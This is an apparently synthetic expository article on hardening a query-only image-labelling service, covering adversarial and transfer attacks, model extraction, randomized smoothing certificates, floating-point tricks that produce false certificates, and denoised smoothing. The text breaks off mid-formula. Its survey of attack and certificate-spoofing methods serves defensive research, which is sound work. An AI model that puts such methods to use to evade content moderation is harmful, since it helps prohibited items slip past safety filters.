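# Defending a query-only classifier with a surrogate model and learned input transformations

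## The problem of improving a classifier that can only be queried

An image classifier is a trained model that takes an image and returns a label, usually with a score for each possible label. Many organisations use a classifier by sending images to a commercial service and receiving the results, without having built the model or holding a copy of it. Research on black-box defence concerns how such customers can make the classifier harder to fool without modifying it.

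Suppose a small classified-advertising site sends every uploaded photograph to an image-labelling service and blocks those labelled as weapons. The service works well on ordinary photographs, but when a seller alters a picture of a pistol, too slightly for a buyer to notice, the service labels it "hair dryer". The site cannot retrain or inspect the model. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) considered a similar customer, who is satisfied with a public service's results on clean images but has no access to the model behind it. Current products still have this weakness. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI and concluded that such services are not a reliable safety barrier on their own.

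### What it means to withstand tampering

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. A precise definition must limit how much an attacker can change the input, because an attacker who could change a whole image could replace it with a picture of a different object. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which an altered image x′ is adversarial if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the natural image x is at most some small ε.

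Two distances are the most common in the literature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 then allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, or of about 0.009 to every value, a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

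Neither distance matches human perception well. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks but produces a large ℓ2 distance, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Carlini and colleagues concede that these limits fit real attackers poorly, but keep them because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

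Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. A more useful figure for the site is the share it gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget, but nobody can usually compute this for a large network, because it requires finding the worst permitted alteration of every image. Adversarial accuracy, the share of images the classifier still gets right under a named attack, gives an upper bound, since a better attack might break more of them. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. An image's certified radius is the size of alteration up to which a proof guarantees an unchanged answer, and certified accuracy at size r is the share of images with a correct answer and a radius of at least r. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, can provide such proofs using only queries.

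### The attacker's access and the defender's

An attacker with full access (the "white-box" case) has the architecture and weights, and can use them to compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, then moves the image back within the budget.

An attacker with query access can only send images and read the classifier's answers, and the difficulty of the attack depends heavily on what those answers contain. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tried to make it output a label they had chosen, using altered images within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 of the originals. The median attack took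 11,550 queries when the classifier returned every class probability, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time in all three settings, so withholding scores increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent the attack.

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without first querying the target. They compute an adversarial example on a model they hold and submit it to the target, hoping the target misclassifies it too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls the attacker's model the "surrogate" and the tendency of such examples to carry over "transferability". These examples also carry over to commercial products. In tests reported in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), the image-labelling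 services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei averaged 60.28% accuracy on clean images and 22.90% under a transfer attack that other researchers had published in 2023.

The term "black-box" can describe the defender's access as well as the attacker's, and the two are separate. Salman and colleagues apply it to the defender: a provider can use the model's internals to build a defence, while a customer can only query the model. Either of them may face any of the attackers above. The service behind the advertising site may run a model that anybody can download, or a former employee may have kept the weights, so an attacker may know the model's internals even if the site does not. Carlini and colleagues therefore hold defences to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and keep secret only small things that are easy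 to replace, such as random noise drawn afresh for each input. A black-box defence is thus one built using only queries, but it must also cope with attackers who have more access than that.

This makes it hard for the site to test its own defense. A full-access attack needs gradients that the site does not have. The site can try query attacks and transfer attacks, but a defense that withstands them may still fail against an attacker who has the weights.

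### Why retraining is out, and what is left

The best-established empirical defence is adversarial training, which teaches the model on attacked images. In symbols, with w for the classifier's weights and L for its loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong answer), it solves

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximization searches for the worst alteration δ of each training image x with true label y, in practice by T steps of projected gradient descent. The outer minimization then adjusts w so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that each batch of images requires T + 1 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

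That expense might deter a provider, but a customer cannot use the method at all, because the usual inner search needs gradients through f and the outer step needs permission to change w. Providers have reasons not to grant either. The weights are valuable property, and Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) add in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* that access to a model's details can let outsiders reconstruct private training data. They also mention medicine, where there are so many separate diagnostic models that retraining each would be impractical even with the owners' consent.

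The customer can therefore act on either the model's inputs or its outputs. Acting on the outputs is easy but has a hard limit, because no function of the scores can tell the tampered pistol from a genuine hair dryer if both receive the same scores. Low confidence isn't a reliable sign of tampering either. In the best-known example in the field, a faint perturbation led a network to label an image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a related problem, images degraded by noise, blur or bad weather. On a benchmark of such images, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 54.1% with a method that refines only the outputs. This damage was accidental rather than adversarial, but a method confined to the outputs has the same limited information in both cases.

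The site has full access to the image before sending it to the service, so it can first pass the image through a function D that tries to undo or mask the tampering. The system then computes f(D(x)) instead of f(x), and f itself doesn't change. The site can also send several noisy copies and take a vote among the results, which requires one query per copy.

### The missing derivative

D could be a fixed operation such as blurring. The more ambitious plan is to learn it: make D a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and tune θ until the service answers well on transformed images. Training a network means computing how the loss ℓ changes with θ. Writing z = D_θ(x) for the transformed image, the chain rule splits that quantity into three factors:

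∂ℓ/∂θ = ∂ℓ/∂f · ∂f/∂z · ∂D_θ(x)/∂θ

The site chose the loss, so it can compute ∂ℓ/∂f from the probabilities the service returns. It also owns D, so it can compute ∂D_θ(x)/∂θ by ordinary backpropagation on its own computer. But it can't backpropagate through the classifier, which runs inside the service, to get the middle factor, which describes how the classifier's outputs respond to small changes in the pixels it receives. For ten classes and a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is a table of 10 by 3,072 numbers, and training needs a new one for each image at each step. Training uses only the product of this table with ∂ℓ/∂f, so the site is missing 3,072 numbers per image, which describe how the loss changes with each pixel value of the transformed image.

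The problem is harder if the service returns only labels. A label stays constant as the pixels vary, except at a decision boundary, where it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a defender would learn nothing from it even if they could obtain it.

The site can work around the missing derivative in three ways. First, it can replace ∂f/∂z with ∂s/∂z, where s is a surrogate, a differentiable model that the site holds in full. Second, it can estimate ∂f/∂z by zeroth-order optimization, which compares the service's outputs at nearby inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 queries for a pixel-by-pixel estimate on one 200 by 200 colour image, which would cost about $384 at the $0.0032 per request that Zhang, Niu and colleagues report for the commercial service Clarifai. Third, it can train D without using f, for instance by adding random noise to clean images and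 penalising the squared difference between D's output and the original.

### Where a surrogate comes from

The easiest surrogate is a public network, such as one trained on ImageNet, which anyone can download and use without querying the hidden model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used public networks to attack Clarifai's model in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They knew nothing about the model or its training data and did not query it to build a substitute, yet most of the untargeted adversarial images they computed on the public networks fooled it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues object that choosing a suitable surrogate requires enough knowledge of the hidden model's task. That is easy for everyday photographs but much harder for brain scans.

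The alternative is to train a surrogate that imitates the classifier, which is called model extraction, or model stealing when an adversary does it. The imitator sends many inputs to the service, records the answers, and trains a local model to reproduce them. As *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes, the local model need not share the target's architecture. A defender can use the same method. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) proposes querying a hidden classifier to obtain a surrogate and then building the defence as though the classifier were open.

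The quality of the copy depends on the images sent as queries. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) reports that querying a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate with photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with different classes, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Querying it with pictures of house numbers (the SVHN set) produced at most 66.6% accuracy under any of the training settings tried. An advertising site with a large archive of its own photographs therefore has an advantage. A defender without suitable images can synthesise them, and the more refined schemes choose each new query where the current surrogate is most uncertain. The defender must still query the classifier, and Zhang, Yao and colleagues warn that imitation can take a very large number of queries even for a task as simple as recognising handwritten digits.

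The form of the answers also matters. When the service returns probabilities, the imitator can train the surrogate to match the whole list of scores, a method called distillation that the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) describes. An answer of 55% pistol and 40% hair dryer shows that the picture is close to the boundary between those two classes. The label "pistol" alone doesn't show this, and one label out of 1,000 classes carries at most ten bits of information. Real services return something in between. Amazon's moderation service returns labels with confidence scores, while Google's, according to Alecci and colleagues, grades each of five categories from very unlikely to very likely.

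### Equal answers, unequal gradients

The natural measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the target. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since a faithful surrogate of a poor classifier repeats its mistakes. But the defender wants the surrogate for its gradients, which can differ from the target's even where the outputs agree.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants on gender, income and tax paid, with weights (0.9, 0.1, 0). Tax is always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant. Adding 1,000 times that quantity to the score changes no applicant's result, so no test on real applicants could distinguish the new model from the old one. But the weights, which are also the gradient of the score, become (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The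 cosine between the old and new gradients is about 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Images allow much more of the same freedom. If natural images lie on an m-dimensional surface in the n-dimensional space of pixel values, with m much smaller than n, matching a classifier on that surface fixes its gradient along the surface but leaves the other n − m directions unconstrained. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier with bounded derivatives and any chosen gradient pattern, another classifier exists that agrees with the original everywhere on the surface and whose gradient, after rescaling, matches the pattern to within a mean squared error of m/n. The proof does not establish whether ordinary training produces such pairs.

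Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks on 100 images that all five classified correctly, and found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. The same pattern appeared in 2026 with newer architectures. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that even networks with the same architecture can classify correctly and still have very dissimilar gradients.

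Surrogates may still be useful. In the same experiments by Liu and colleagues, images computed to fool one network reduced the others' accuracy to between 5% and 39%, while random noise of about the same size left every network above 66%. The distortions were large, but the networks' decision boundaries lined up well even though their gradients at the starting image did not.

The chain rule gives the defender a more exact condition. Let v_f and v_s be the gradients of the loss with respect to the transformed image, taken through the service and through the surrogate, and let J = ∂D_θ(x)/∂θ. A small training step of size η computed on the surrogate changes the loss on the real service by approximately −η · v_fᵀ J Jᵀ v_s, so the step helps when v_fᵀ J Jᵀ v_s is positive. This is not the same as a large cosine between v_f and v_s, because J keeps only the directions in which D can move its output.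 If D produced only natural-looking images, and the surrogate matched the service's probabilities exactly on all such images, the two gradients would agree in all of those directions, and even large disagreement elsewhere would do no harm. But a half-trained D also produces unnatural-looking images, and no surrogate matches exactly. Neither high fidelity nor a low cosine settles whether a given surrogate will work, so the defender has to train D and test it on the service.

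## What can be guaranteed from queries alone

The advertising site would prefer a proof of robustness to a record of attacks survived, but it would have to base that proof on the service's answers alone. For an arbitrary classifier, those answers can prove little. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) studied a customer who checks a supplier's model by querying it. The customer can easily estimate the model's accuracy, using one query per labelled image. Certifying its robustness is harder, and they showed that for some quite simple classes of model the number of queries needed has no upper limit. An image has an enormous number of near neighbours, and the model may err on one that nobody has queried.

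Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier, which the site builds from the service. The new classifier's answer depends on the service's average behavior over a wide region around the image, so an isolated error hardly affects it.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any function from images to labels, called the base classifier. Let ε be random noise that adds an independent Gaussian value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

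g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Two earlier groups had proved that g resists small alterations, but the radii they obtained were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB, where pA is at least pB. Then g(x + δ) = A for every alteration δ whose ℓ2 length is below

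R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and about 2 at 0.977. It is negative below 0.5 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

If σ is 0.25 and the service labels 80% of the noisy copies "pistol" and 15% "hair dryer", R is 0.125 × (0.84 + 1.04), or about 0.23. If only the 80% is known, the site can still assume that one other label received the remaining 20%. The formula then reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives 0.21.

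### Why the radius holds

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. When an attacker alters the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ. The defender knows that f labels at least a share pA of the original cloud as A, and needs to find the smallest share of the moved cloud that f could label A.

For a noisy image z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original cloud is

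exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio rises as z moves further in the direction of δ. The worst possible base classifier therefore labels as A the points with the lowest ratio, starting with those furthest in the opposite direction and continuing until they make up a share pA of the original cloud. These points fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, implies that no other arrangement is worse for the defender.

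The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The alteration brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖, which leaves A with a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. That share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA), the two-class radius. The flat-boundary classifier is also a possible f, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

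*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives another proof, which handles any number of classes at once. Write P_c(x) for the share of noisy copies that f labels c. For any f, Φ⁻¹(P_c(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. An alteration of length ‖δ‖ can therefore lower this quantity for A, and raise it for a rival, by at most ‖δ‖/σ each. A's quantity stays larger as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is smaller than the initial gap, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

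### What a bad surrogate can and cannot spoil

Neither proof uses any property of f, which can be a network of any size or a set of hand-written rules, and can even give random answers. So the site can put an input transformation D in front of the service and treat the combination as the base classifier, which is how denoised smoothing works. Salman and colleagues state that the guarantee then applies to the combination, not to the original classifier.

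The site uses the surrogate only while training D. If the surrogate's gradients are misleading, D will clean up noisy images badly, the service's votes will be more divided, and pA will fall. The radius then shrinks, possibly to zero, but any radius that remains is still valid because the votes came from the real service. The site cannot count the surrogate's votes to save money, because the resulting certificate would cover only the surrogate, however faithful the copy.

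Some such transformation is usually necessary, because the noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. With σ at 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a common ImageNet input size, it is about 97. The guarantees cover only attacks of length below 1. An ordinary classifier wasn't trained on images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, which a customer can't do.

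### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the site has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, uses only labels, so it works on a service that doesn't return scores.

The site first sends a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments, and takes the most common label as its guess at A. It then sends a much larger batch of n fresh copies and counts the number k that receive the guessed label. The count excludes the first batch because a label that wins a small vote often does so partly by chance, and counting those votes again would overstate its true share.

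The next step allows for luck in the second batch. The site picks a failure probability α, usually 0.001, and computes a lower confidence bound on pA. This is the value of p at which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α:

P( Binomial(n, p) ≥ k ) = α

If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. When it returns an answer, the label and the radius are both right for g with probability at least 1 − α. A wrong guess in the first batch usually leads only to an abstention, because a label that isn't the true winner has a share of at most one half.

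If the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 copies "pistol", the bound is about 0.87 rather than 0.90, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.28 rather than 0.32. With only 100 copies, CERTIFY abstains unless at least 66 get the same label.

In the best case, a unanimous vote, the bound is α^(1/n), which limits the radius however robust the pipeline is. The table gives the maximum radius for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, along with the cost of the counting queries at Clarifai's price of $0.0032 per request.

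| Counting queries | Lower bound on pA | Largest certifiable radius | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 | $0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | $3.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | $32 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | $320 |

Each tenfold increase in queries raises the ceiling by less than the one before, and a million queries would raise it only to about 1.09. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a single graphics card. Researchers with their own model can tolerate that, but a customer who pays per request will probably stop at 1,000.

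More noise also raises the largest radius that can be certified, since the radius is proportional to σ, but it makes the images harder to classify. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, the best setting they tried was σ = 1.00, which certified 12% and lowered clean accuracy to 44%. The standard proof requires the same σ for all images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ can vary between images as long as it stays constant within each certified ball.

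### Using certificates on uploads

The site has only the uploaded image, which somebody may already have altered, so it can certify a ball around the upload but not around the original photograph. This is just as useful because distance is symmetric. If the original lies inside the ball, g gives the original and the upload the same label.

For routine use, the PREDICT procedure needs fewer queries than certification and returns a label without a radius. It sends n noisy copies of the input to the classifier and compares the two most common labels. It abstains if the most common label's lead could easily be due to chance. It returns a label other than g's with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ at 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with n at 100, 4% at 1,000 and 1% at 10,000.

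An attacker can exploit the abstentions. An alteration slightly shorter than the certified radius can leave the vote so close that PREDICT can't determine g's answer from a small sample and abstains, even though that answer hasn't changed. The attack succeeds despite the certificate if the site publishes such photographs, but only wastes a human moderator's time if the site sends them for review.

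### What a certificate leaves uncovered

The service itself still misclassifies the tampered photograph of the pistol. If another part of the site sends photographs directly to the service, without the noise and the vote, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The guarantee also means only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. If the service labels 99% of the noisy copies of a pistol photograph "hair dryer", CERTIFY will return "hair dryer" with a large radius, and every alteration within that radius will get the same wrong answer. The site can catch such errors on labelled test photographs but not on new uploads.

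Each certificate can still be false, with probability up to α. With α at 0.001, a site that certifies 1,000 images should expect up to one false certificate. To have 99.9% confidence that all 1,000 hold, it can set α to one in a million for each image, because the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 0.95 to 0.91.

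The certified ball contains only alterations that are short in ℓ2 distance, so it usually leaves out one-pixel shifts, small rotations and visible stickers.

The theorem covers a single function f, so the certificates no longer apply once the provider replaces its model, which can happen overnight. The site then has to count the votes again. This matters most to a customer, who may not hear of the change. At Clarifai's price, certifying 500 test images with 100,100 queries each costs about $160,000. With 1,100 queries each it costs $1,760, but no radius can then exceed 0.62.

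The service's answers must also not depend on earlier queries. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. Anyone who certified it early would hold a false certificate. A commercial service could similarly change its answers in response to a burst of nearly identical images. The theorem does allow random functions, however. If a provider testing a new model assigns each request to the old or the new one by an independent draw with fixed odds, the mixture is a random function, and the certificate holds until the odds change.

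### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Many papers measure attacks in ℓ∞ distance. If each of an input's d values changes by at most t, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most t√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers every change whose ℓ∞ size is at most R/√d.

Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing by the square root of the number of values in the image, which shrinks it considerably. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the same radius covers only about 0.33/255. The smallest possible change to a value in an ordinary image file is 1/255, so the ℓ∞ guarantee covers no changes to such a file. The ℓ2 guarantee still covers some, such as changes of 1/255 to any 16,000 of the values, about a tenth of the total.

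A common benchmark lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255. To cover every such change to a 224 by 224 image, the site would need to certify an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, which would make any photograph unrecognizable.

### Whether other noise would do better

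Gaussian noise works well for ℓ2 distance, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might work equally well for other distances. Three papers in 2020 showed that this mostly does not hold for ℓ∞.

The simplest argument is in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020). They assume that the noise on each value is independent, drawn from one symmetric continuous distribution with variance σ². Consider a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the pixel values. The noise changes that sum by about σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by t changes it by td, with no cancellation. So a t of roughly σ/√d is enough to compete with the noise, whatever the shape of the distribution. In full, where p1 and p2 are the probabilities of the top two labels and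 p1 is at least one half, no such noise can certify an ℓ∞ radius above

σ/(2√2 · √d) × ( 1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2 )

With σ = 0.25, p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.01, the ℓ∞ limit is about 1.2/255 for a 224 by 224 image. Gaussian noise achieves 0.38/255, so a better distribution could improve on it by a factor of three at most. Some distributions, such as uniform noise over a cube, do much worse, with an ℓ∞ limit that falls in proportion to 1/d rather than 1/√d.

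Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, including one in which the noise on different pixels is dependent. They require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the top label leads by more than some margin m. The noise distribution must then stay almost the same after any permitted shift, since otherwise some base classifier could tell the shifted distribution from the original. They derive that, for an ℓ∞ radius of t and an image with d pixel values, the noise variance must be at least of order dt²(1 − m)/m² on at least 99% of those values. The required variance thus grows in proportion to d, while the range of pixel values stays fixed. They conclude that certifying in ℓ2 and dividing the radius by √d is already almost the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

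The broadest result allows the noise to differ arbitrarily from one image to another. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, assume only that for any two images at least one unit apart, some base classifier can still distinguish them after the noise is added. Under that condition, they prove that in a two-class problem the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d and the ℓ2 radius cannot grow with d. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem cannot be used to calculate a limit for a particular image size.

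All three results concern what anyone can certify for every base classifier with given vote shares, so none proves that a particular service is fragile. A good image classifier surely doesn't decide by total brightness, but a defender who knows only the vote shares cannot rule that out. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more information about the base classifier. One existing method does this, but they report that it is about 100 times slower. They also leave open whether schemes designed for many classes could do better, though current ones compare only the top two labels and face the same limit.

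For real images, the guarantee can also be extended to larger alterations, because neighbouring pixels are alike. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of a picture stays recognisable under more noise. The site could shrink each 224 by 224 upload to 56 by 56 by averaging blocks of four by four pixels, then add the noise. Averaging reduces the ℓ2 size of any alteration at least fourfold, so a radius of 0.5 on the small picture covers 2.0 on the upload, and an ℓ∞ change of 1.3/255 rather than 0.33/255. Shrinking also loses detail, which may matter when the pistol is in a corner of the photograph.

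Later work develops the same idea. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) removes directions in which natural images hardly vary but attackers can still do damage, then smooths in the remaining smaller space. This increases the volume of the certified region, but not necessarily its radius in every direction. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in two lower-dimensional spaces and derives from them an ℓ2 radius for the full image. However, in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues still describe smoothing as able to certify only against small attacks, with some loss of accuracy on legitimate images.

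### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein showed that this difference can produce false certificates. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the result, and the rounding leaves a trace of the original value. They built a one-pixel classifier that detects this trace. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input exactly.

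With σ at 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of the value 210/255 passed the test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The smoothed classifier therefore gives the two values different labels, although they are 0.82 apart. Even with a cautious confidence bound, the usual calculation gave a certified radius of 1.26 around 210/255, which wrongly includes 0.

The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built a two-class classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest supplier could use a similar trick to pass an inspection on a known test set. An honest service is unlikely to contain such a mechanism, and standard and corrected certificates were nearly identical on the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested.

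Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius may not be enough to protect against rounding errors. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked other kinds of certificate, for linear models and for a network verifier, by searching for rounding errors just inside the certified radius. They found that the size of the error depends on the model and the data, and that some attacks succeeded even after they had reduced the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed upper and lower limits through every calculation.

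Smoothing has a simpler repair. Voráček and Hein round the noisy image to a fixed grid of whole-number pixel values before the classifier receives it, which removes the trace. Since only the rounded values matter, they also avoid adding floating-point noise. Instead, they compute the probability of each rounded value to high precision and sample from these values using random whole numbers. In the one-pixel example, this shrinks the false certificate to the correct radius of 0.6. When they drew the noise once and reused it for all images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. This reuse is legitimate, but one bad draw may spoil several certificates.

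Noisy pixel values can fall below black or above white and are rarely whole numbers, so the customer must clip and round them to make a file that the service accepts. The service may then resize the picture or compress it as a JPEG. The certificate remains valid because these steps all happen after the noise is added. The base classifier is everything between the noisy image and the returned label, including the denoiser, the file format and the service's own processing, and the theorem holds for any such function. If compression ruins the picture, the votes split among more labels and the radius falls, just as with a poor denoiser.

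If the site instead compresses each upload before adding noise, the certified ball surrounds the compressed image. Two uploads that differ by less than R can be further apart than R after compression, because rounding can turn a tiny difference into a whole rounding step. The site then has no guarantee for the file the seller sent, unless it can bound how much the preprocessing increases distances, as it can for averaging.

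## Denoised smoothing with surrogate classifiers

A smoothing certificate is valid for any classifier, but it is of little use unless the classifier recognises most of the noisy copies, which services trained on ordinary photographs do not. To address this, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, in which the customer trains a second network, the denoiser, to clean each noisy copy before it is sent to the service.

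### Why ordinary classifiers fail on noisy images

With σ at 0.25, the noise moves a typical pixel value by about a quarter of the range from black to white. People can usually still recognise the subject, at least in a large picture, but a network trained on clean photographs does much worse. It relies on edges, textures and slight differences in colour, and the noise hides fine texture and creates false edges everywhere. None of its training images had such noise, so its predictions on noisy images can be almost anything.

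Salman and colleagues smoothed ResNet-110, a 110-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, without a denoiser. They could certify a correct answer at a radius of 0.25 on only 7% of the test images. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 10% at that radius, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size.

The classifier also needs more than a simple majority of correct labels on the noisy copies. By the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), with σ at 0.25, it must label 84% of them correctly to certify a radius of 0.25 and 97.7% to certify a radius of 0.5. The allowance for sampling error raises both figures a little. Doubling σ to 0.5 would lower the requirement for a radius of 0.5 to 84%, but the pictures would be twice as noisy.

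Since the site can't train the service on noisy images, it has to make them look more like the images the service was trained on.

### Removing noise that the defender added

The denoiser D only has to remove Gaussian noise from each copy before the service f labels it, which is much easier than undoing an attack. Attackers choose their alterations after studying the defence, so a network trained to remove known attacks may fail on new ones. The site, however, draws the noise itself from a distribution it chose. It can make as many training examples as it likes, each with a known right answer, by adding noise to clean photographs, so it needs no adversarial examples. It also doesn't have to keep D secret, because the certificate holds even against an attacker who has D's weights.

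D does not have to remove the attacker's alteration, which is still present in every copy. The alteration can still shift the votes, even when it is much smaller than the total noise. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an alteration might have length 0.5 and the noise length 97, but the noise spreads over 150,528 directions. Its component along any one of them is typically only about 0.25, half the size of the alteration. The smoothing theorem limits how far an attack can shift the votes, whatever D does with the altered copies.

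The site has to train D for the noise level it plans to use. In the code that Salman and colleagues released, each training run uses one value of σ, and the certification run uses the denoiser trained for that value. A site that later wants larger radii would train another denoiser for heavier noise, without changing the service. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the customer must still train a denoiser, though not a classifier.

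### The reconstruction loss and the stability loss

The obvious way to train D is to penalise the difference between its output and the clean image. The reconstruction loss is the average squared error over training images and random noise:

L_MSE = average of ‖D_θ(x + ε) − x‖²

No classifier appears in this formula. The site can train D on any collection of photographs, without labels, queries or a surrogate.

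The drawback of minimising squared error is that it produces blurred images. Suppose that, given the noisy image, a pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). Guessing either colour gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while guessing mid-grey gives 0.25, so the best output is a grey that was not in the original. In general, the output that minimises expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and averaging blurs detail. If the service recognises a pistol partly by the texture of its grip, a denoiser that blurs the grip may cause the pistol class to lose the vote, even if the denoiser's pixel error is as low as possible.

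The stability loss asks for the right classification and ignores appearance. Let F be a differentiable classifier that returns a probability for each class, and let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to the clean image. Then

L_Stab = average of ℓ_CE( F(D_θ(x + ε)), f(x) )

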